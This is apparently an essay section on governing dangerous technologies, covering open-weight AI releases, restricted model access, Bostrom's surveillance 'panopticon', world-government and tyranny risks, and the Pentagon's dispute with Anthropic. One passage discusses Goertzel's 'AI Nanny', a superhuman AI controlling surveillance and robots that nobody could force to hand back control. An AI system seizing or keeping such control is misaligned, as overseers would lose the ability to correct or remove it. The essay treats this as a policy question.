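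Alexander's argument is shrewd about politics and takes the benefits of open models seriously. But a ban can't recall models that people have already downloaded. If an open model enabled the first serious attack and governments took six months to agree on a response, developers might release several better models in that time, and criminals could keep the best of them permanently. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers either. Alexander admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one. He thinks it more likely that AI will also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking will alarm people in any case. However, alarm about hacking might improve computer security without leading to defences against biological attacks, such as air filters.

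Congress has so far worried more about China than about openness. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

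These measures address the danger that companies will depend on software from a hostile country, which might contain hidden faults. They would do little about misuse, because criminals don't need federal contracts. More American open models could increase misuse if they were better than the Chinese ones. The two chairs accept the main practical argument for openness, that companies want cheap models they can adapt to their own needs.

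### Restricted access

A developer can limit a model to selected users instead of releasing it to everyone or keeping it inside the company. Anthropic did this with one of the two models it released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

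Restricted access lets the people who protect hospitals and banks use abilities that would be dangerous if everyone had them. Anthropic can watch how they use the model and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it, so it can still correct a mistake. But the restrictions also burden the public. Alexander complains that an earlier Fable "seizes up" when someone asks it a biology question, and a student or a small-town doctor may have no institution to apply through.

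In June the journalist Tom Uren had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that such restrictions were already pointless because downloadable models were catching up too quickly. He is right that Anthropic can't keep an ability scarce for long, but restrictions can still determine who gets it first. AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by six or seven months, anyone could download equally capable ones by October or November. AISI cautioned that open developers might not repeat those jumps on the same schedule, but a bank's security team would be unwise to count on more time.

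### What a few months buy

Six months is long enough to repair many known flaws in important software, if work starts on the first day. But the repairs can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes a 29 October report on the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers work in public, so a security fix is visible before users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who spent months finding a flaw could therefore lose their advantage in the days between publishing the fix and delivering it.

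Firefox's developers could deliver fixes faster, or keep them secret until users had them. Secrecy would make development slightly less open, but only temporarily, because they could publish the code as soon as the update was out. The choice makes less difference to the many organisations that take weeks or months to install updates.

Six months helps defenders much less against a biological threat than against hacking, because it is too short to fit filters to most buildings or vaccinate the world. The case for delaying a model's release is therefore stronger when the danger is biological, and a delay of a few months may not be enough.

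A developer could instead tie a release to the state of the defences, and publish the weights once the fixes were installed or the filters were in place. That would make more sense than a fixed date, but someone would have to judge when the defences were ready. At present each company judges for itself, and a less careful one can make the others' waiting pointless by releasing a similar model. A government could set a common standard for its own companies, but a worldwide standard would need the agreement of China, where developers release most of the best open models.

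## Central control as the alternative, and the risk of lasting tyranny

A common standard for releasing AI models would work only if somebody could enforce it in every country, including those that didn't want it. Bostrom asks what it would take to enforce rules like this for every dangerous technology. He considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: stop inventing things, change what potential attackers want, police individuals far more closely, or govern states far more firmly.

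He expects little from the first two, which leaves policing and government. Giving up particular lines of research can make sense, but he thinks ending technological progress altogether would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe. He also guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause disaster with many such weapons.

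### Watching everyone all the time

Preventive policing means stopping a crime before anyone commits it. Bostrom describes an extreme version, which he calls a "high-tech panopticon". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. In it, everyone on Earth wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time to identify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. It sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and cars.

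The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigator needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government might use the tags.

He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could wear one for less than 1 per cent of annual world output. The tags might also save money by preventing ordinary crime. But people would still have to check what the AI found. If it referred one minute of each person's life to an officer every month, the world would need more than 800,000 full-time officers to watch each recording once.

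Even an accurate system would mostly accuse innocent people, because mass murderers are so rare. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and the system catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter, and miss 80 plotters. Missing 80 might be tolerable if each could kill a dozen people, but not if each could start a plague that kills billions. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

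Bostrom also argues that waiting for such an attack before building a worldwide surveillance system could be fatal, because the system would take years to build. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took power next. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might still be safer than one that frightened governments rush to build in a crisis.

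### Governing the states as well

Surveillance in most countries would not be enough if a single attacker anywhere could kill billions. Bostrom writes that even one state's refusal to monitor its citizens would then be unacceptable. He compares a well-run democracy that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

A world authority would also have to stop states from attacking each other. It could order them all to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep a nuclear arsenal of its own to deter cheats. In Bostrom's argument, it needs to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation and could leave most other matters to national governments. But his argument doesn't require the authority to be legitimate. He writes that, for this one danger, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would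 do.

He doubts states would reach an agreement in time. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that an accident could destroy them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. Yet several decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom's own list of dangers summarises the case against him well. Better surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew everything they said was recorded might become bland and cautious. If the wrong ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live.

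He does not say that anyone should build such a system now, and he leaves the overall verdict open. He calls the vulnerable world hypothesis a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

Critics often miss this. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) calls extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presented the panopticon as Bostrom's plan. When a reader objected, Tabarrok admitted that some of his language had been sloppy, but he still thought Bostrom was recommending surveillance for a world that did contain such technologies. Bostrom is partly to blame for the confusion. The summary for policymakers at the top of his paper, which may be all a busy official reads,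 states that civilisation "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general ability to cope with inventions of this type.

### An AI nanny or a democratic regulator

Although Ben Goertzel distrusts self-appointed elites, he explored the idea of having a machine guard the world. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of many robots. It would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, while helping to end disease, scarcity and involuntary death. The singularity in the title is the point at which machines much cleverer than people would transform the world.

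Goertzel wanted strict limits on the Nanny. It would resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would avoid doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. He presented the Nanny as an option worth studying and did not insist that anyone build it.

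An AI Nanny would not take bribes or grow old, and it could watch billions of people without employing officers who might abuse their position. But its builders would have to give it the right goals before they gave it control of the robots. If they knew how to do that reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem that the Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve. The 200-year limit also depends on the Nanny having the right goals, because nobody could force it to leave.

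The sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, preferred human institutions. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he defended "democratic transhumanism", the view that people benefit most from technology when democratic governments make it safe and available to everyone. In a later essay on apocalyptic technologies, he rejected Joy's proposal to give them up. He wanted global agencies to regulate genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, building on the experience of controlling nuclear and biological weapons.

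Hughes's regulators would inspect laboratories and products, which is much less intrusive than recording everyone's life. They would also share out the benefits, which would give poorer countries a reason to cooperate. But a global agency that answers to governments is only as democratic as those governments, and many of them are dictatorships. Democracies can also resist inspections. Negotiators spent ten years on an inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, until the United States withdrew its support in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk.

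### Why tyrannies have ended so far

The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about central control than about most of the dangers it is meant to prevent. He wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake their people by controlling nearly every part of life, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan asks whether the main ones were bound to be short-lived or whether that was just luck.

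He thinks it was mostly luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war he could have avoided. Stalin and Mao were never more secure than when millions of their people were starving. Their systems softened after they died, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping gave Chinese farmers back control of their work. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms grew beyond his control.

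Caplan believes these leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state can shield its future leaders from such comparisons and from foreign ideas by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from its neighbours and gradually becomes too weak to resist them.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its leaders would have no freer country to envy and no rival to keep up with, so they could let science and the economy stagnate. Stagnation might even make them safer, since it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threaten the regime. Orwell's world of three hostile tyrannies could also last, because people in each would see only misery abroad.

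Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admitted that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. He thinks that a united world would probably avoid lasting tyranny, but that uniting it is still among the most dangerous things people could do.

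New technology could make his estimate too low. Death forced a change of leader in both Moscow and Beijing, which gave reform a chance, and the life extension that many transhumanists want could remove that chance. AI could also replace police and officials who might otherwise lose faith in the regime. Bostrom says in a note that a centralised AI police force and robot workers would make it easier for a ruler to kill much of the population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. But he thinks the ruler would usually have less reason to do so, since the same machines would keep the ruler secure and could make everyone rich.

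Caplan also argues that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters, because people who report bad news look disloyal. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. But such governments can do very well at goals that mainly require resources and force, as Stalin did when he got nuclear weapons remarkably fast. A world government might therefore succeed in building a huge surveillance system but fail to learn that it had a fatal flaw.

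### The power to prevent disaster and the will to use it

Robin Hanson has a different worry about world government, which applies even to a democratic one. In his blog post *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who will die if it ever turns suicidal. To live to 83, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. Separate countries rarely share a mood, but a world government could act on a single mood everywhere at once. Hanson also fears that a world government would slowly decay, as large organisations and empires tend to, with no competitor to replace it.

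How much Hanson's point matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance of making a terrible mistake in a given year, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that such a mistake ruins the whole world.

| Kind of mistake | One world government | Ten independent states |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins the world only if every government makes it | 1% | Almost zero |
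| Ruins the world if any government makes it | 1% | About 10% |

A disastrous economic policy belongs in the first row, because people can see that it has failed and then copy a neighbour's policy or leave. An engineered plague belongs in the second. Hanson is therefore right about most of what governments do, and Bostrom is right about a small number of technologies, if such technologies exist. An authority that dealt only with those technologies could provide the benefit in the second row without the harm in the first, as long as it never extended its powers.

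Tabarrok doubts that a world government would use its power to prevent disasters. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* he points out that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country pays them. This happens because a few farmers gain a lot and lobby hard, while everyone else loses a little and hardly notices. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people, who would notice even less. It might be no more likely to choose the safest policy on engineered viruses than today's governments are to choose the best policy on farming.

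He adds that the authority's first priority would be to stay in power. It would have good reason to suppress dissent, to block inventions that might enrich its rivals and to develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. A state with total surveillance could survive a plague that killed many of its subjects, so it might not try very hard to prevent one, and might even cause one.

A reader replied that Bostrom, in the passage Tabarrok quoted, does not say that a government able to take the right action is sure to take it. The reader also suggested that strong controls might be needed for only a few dangerous decades. Tabarrok's comparison with farm subsidies also has a weakness, because rulers and their families can catch a plague but lose almost nothing from a subsidy. Governments sometimes act well when the danger is shared and easy to understand, as when they eradicated smallpox. Tabarrok's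 point about staying in power is harder to answer, because a ruler who wants to keep emergency powers can always claim that the dangerous decades are not over.

### How fear and repression feed each other

Central control could also create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Red Guards beat a physicist to death in front of his daughter, Ye Wenjie. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies have radicalised a significant share of the few people who would destroy civilisation. Surveillance might slowly become oppressive and radicalise more people, and the larger threat would then justify more surveillance.

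Whether the circle makes everyone less safe depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops 90 per cent of attacks but makes five times as many people want to attack, the number of successful attacks still falls by half. That number would rise only if there were more than ten times as many attackers. If the surveillance stops only half of all attacks, anything more than a doubling of attackers makes everyone less safe. Ćirković's effect is therefore most dangerous when surveillance is harsh enough to make people hate the system but too ineffective to catch them.

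A novel is weak evidence for how strong the effect is, and the real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, was tortured in Egyptian prisons in the early 1980s, and his biographers often trace part of his extremism to it. But Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that tried to start epidemics, formed in democratic Japan.

Ćirković does not reject Bostrom's analysis. He notes that Bostrom intends his measures to grow with the threat, and he wants people to try less dangerous measures first. He proposes fighting totalitarianism and having researchers map which technologies lead to which others, so that people could recognise a dangerous invention before anyone made it. Such a map would help regulators, but a detailed one would also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

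Cremer and Kemp think the danger lies in how governments react to fear. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led it to let the president alone order the use of nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this made the country safer, and they see little evidence that mass surveillance has stopped terrorist attacks there. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even allowing for how severe each disaster was. That may be partly because badly run governments both declare sweeping emergencies and handle disasters poorly.

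Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking. Scholars who study human extinction are a small and unusual group, and their recommendations could affect everyone. Cremer and Kemp would put these recommendations to citizens' assemblies, whose members study a question together before voting, and then seek wider public approval. They argue that varied groups tend to make better judgements, and that voters are unlikely to accept a policy that would sacrifice many of them.

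This is a good safeguard against a few experts who have talked themselves into something terrible, but it may work poorly after an attack, when frightened voters could demand the measures that Cremer and Kemp oppose, as Bostrom expects. Citizens' assemblies would be most useful before an attack, while people can still calmly decide which powers no emergency would justify.

In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, recalls that governments have often used threats to justify taking away people's freedom, and that some of the threats were real. There were many Soviet spies in America during Senator McCarthy's anti-communist campaign, and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed were partly aimed at real terrorists. Barak thinks people later realised that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He concludes that no company,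 government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, however good its intentions.

Barak's examples show that a real danger does not by itself justify a new power. But neither spies nor terrorists could have killed a billion people, so the examples are weak evidence about how much freedom would be worth giving up to stop someone who could. Barak wants people to check how large each risk is and whether a proposed safeguard works, not to accept any level of danger. He warns that if they tried to remove every risk, they would lose their liberty and fail anyway.

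### When central control would be worth the risk

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to stop people from misusing powerful technologies, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that do this. How to choose between the dangers of misuse and totalitarianism depends on how likely and how bad each one is.

Suppose that without central control, the next century has a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of a tyranny that nobody can remove. Central control cuts the chance of catastrophe to 3 per cent but raises the chance of tyranny to 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they are useful for seeing what the decision turns on. If a catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm and lasting tyranny as *t* units, the expected harm in hundredths of a unit is:

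- without control: 10 + *t*
- with control: 3 + 9*t*

The two are equal when 7 = 8*t*, so control is better only if lasting tyranny is less than seven-eighths as bad as the catastrophe.

| Harm from lasting tyranny (*t*) | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.875 | 10.875 | 10.875 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 21 |

Whether central control is worth the risk of lasting tyranny depends on the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Many people would choose control to prevent human extinction, because even after a very long tyranny the survivors might one day be free. But Bostrom set his threshold for catastrophe at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Civilisation could recover from that within a few generations, whereas a tyranny that lasted a thousand years would ruin the lives of far more people. An argument that justifies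 central control to avoid extinction may therefore not justify it for a smaller disaster.

The likelihood of a dangerous invention matters too. Suppose the 10 and 3 per cent risks of catastrophe apply only if somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and there is a 30 per cent chance of that. Control then reduces the overall risk of catastrophe by only 2.1 percentage points, but the surveillance system adds 8 points to the risk of tyranny whether or not anyone makes the discovery. Control is then worth having only if tyranny is at most about a quarter as bad as catastrophe. This is the best argument for waiting until a danger is clearer, though Bostrom fears there may not be time to wait.

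Changing the design of central control may do more good than arguing over *t*. If safeguards cut the chance of tyranny under central control from 9 per cent to 2, central control would be the better choice unless tyranny were more than seven times as bad as the catastrophe.

### Letting people watch the watchers

David Brin proposed one such safeguard in *The Transparent Society* (1998), long before he wanted AIs to inform on each other. He argued that cameras would soon be everywhere, and that what mattered was who could use them. He compared a city where the pictures go only to the police with one where anyone can look through any public camera, including those in the police station.

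The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't give people equal power. If a police officer asks to see your identity card, seeing the officer's card in return doesn't help you much, because only the officer can arrest you. This is true, but a recording can bring in others who do have power. In 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. The video mattered because an independent court could consider it. Under a government that controlled the courts, Brin's second city might offer little more protection than the first.

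Two-way transparency also works better against some dangers than others. Neighbours with access to cameras might notice somebody stockpiling explosives. But if anyone could watch the work inside a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, an attacker could learn the techniques.

Nielsen hopes for surveillance that would reliably detect catastrophic plans while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong guarantees and admits that a mathematical proof is impossible. He is surprised that Apple and Google have done so little harm to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, which he finds encouraging because it means that designers have hardly begun to try the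 obvious improvements.

His comparison with Apple may be too reassuring, because Apple can't imprison anyone and its customers can buy another phone. But some of what he wants already exists on a small scale. SecureDNA, a free service for companies that make DNA to order, uses encryption to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the customer's order or the list. This lets a company block a request for a deadly virus while learning almost nothing about anyone else's research.

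Bostrom suggests something similar for larger systems. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only the information needed for one decision. Suppose there are five bodies, a would-be tyrant has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing permission in a real emergency.

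| Whose permission the system needs | Chance that a tyrant can use it | Chance that it fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 5% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three of five is much better in both respects than relying on one. But the figures assume that the bodies are independent, and a coup or a panic could affect all five together. Encryption can stop an official from reading more than the rules allow, but a parliament could still change the rules, and the cameras would already be in place.

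### Controlling only the dangerous parts

A government can avoid most of these problems by watching a few materials and machines instead of everyone. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures like these, such as checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, tracking key equipment and protecting whistleblowers better. A government could also have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He warns that narrow controls cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

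Central controls work best when the dangerous ingredient is rare and hard to hide. In another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor more than a thousand nuclear facilities because enriching uranium takes large, expensive plants. Biology has no comparable bottleneck. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, so with enough food a single cell could have a billion descendants in ten hours. Nouri and Chyba compare inspecting the world's biology laboratories to inspecting its computers for hacking tools, which would require a remarkably invasive system.

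The United States already checks people who handle certain dangerous germs, and has taken this more seriously since the anthrax letters of 2001. Bostrom sees two gaps in these checks. A person who fails can look for a job in a country with laxer rules, and the checks protect samples of germs, while the danger lies increasingly in information. Screening DNA orders helps with the second gap, because someone with the right information still has to turn it into a physical molecule. Screening would help much less if cheap machines let people make long stretches of DNA at home.

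Advanced AI chips, like uranium, are easier to control than bacteria, because only a few companies can make them and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. But a given AI capability needs fewer chips each year, so a government that wanted to keep it scarce would eventually have to track computers in people's homes. If the government extended its control to more people at each step instead of giving it up, a rule that first applied to a dozen companies could end up resembling the panopticon without anyone having chosen that.

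One way to prevent this is to set an end date for a control at the start. Legislators could let it expire unless they renew it, and forbid extending it to home computers. The control would then mainly provide time for work on vaccines, air filters and software repairs, and people who wanted it to last longer would have to argue for it again.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Private companies might also restrain a state by refusing to let it use their technology for certain purposes. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full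 court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

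The government's concern was reasonable. An army can't easily depend on a supplier that might disable its equipment during a war, and voters did not elect Anthropic's managers to decide how to defend the country. Barak's warning against letting any one entity take charge applies to AI companies as well as to governments.

But the case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make surveillance safe by giving several independent bodies a veto. Anthropic tried to rule out one use that an open society should fear, and the government treated the company's influence over the technology as a danger in itself. This happened in a democracy that was at peace at home, and the government could replace the model with a competitor's. A government that believed it was preventing a plague would probably be less patient with anyone who could switch off its surveillance.

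The California ruling is more encouraging, because a court ruled against the government on a matter that the government called national security. Anthropic could also argue its case publicly without anyone going to prison. A world government would have to preserve these protections, and a company that lost in its courts could not move to another country.

The assurances Anthropic wanted would have covered only Claude. The Pentagon could have bought or downloaded another model and used it for the same surveillance. A law against mass surveillance would apply whichever model the government used, but Congress would have to pass it, and someone outside the government would need a way to find out when an agency broke it.
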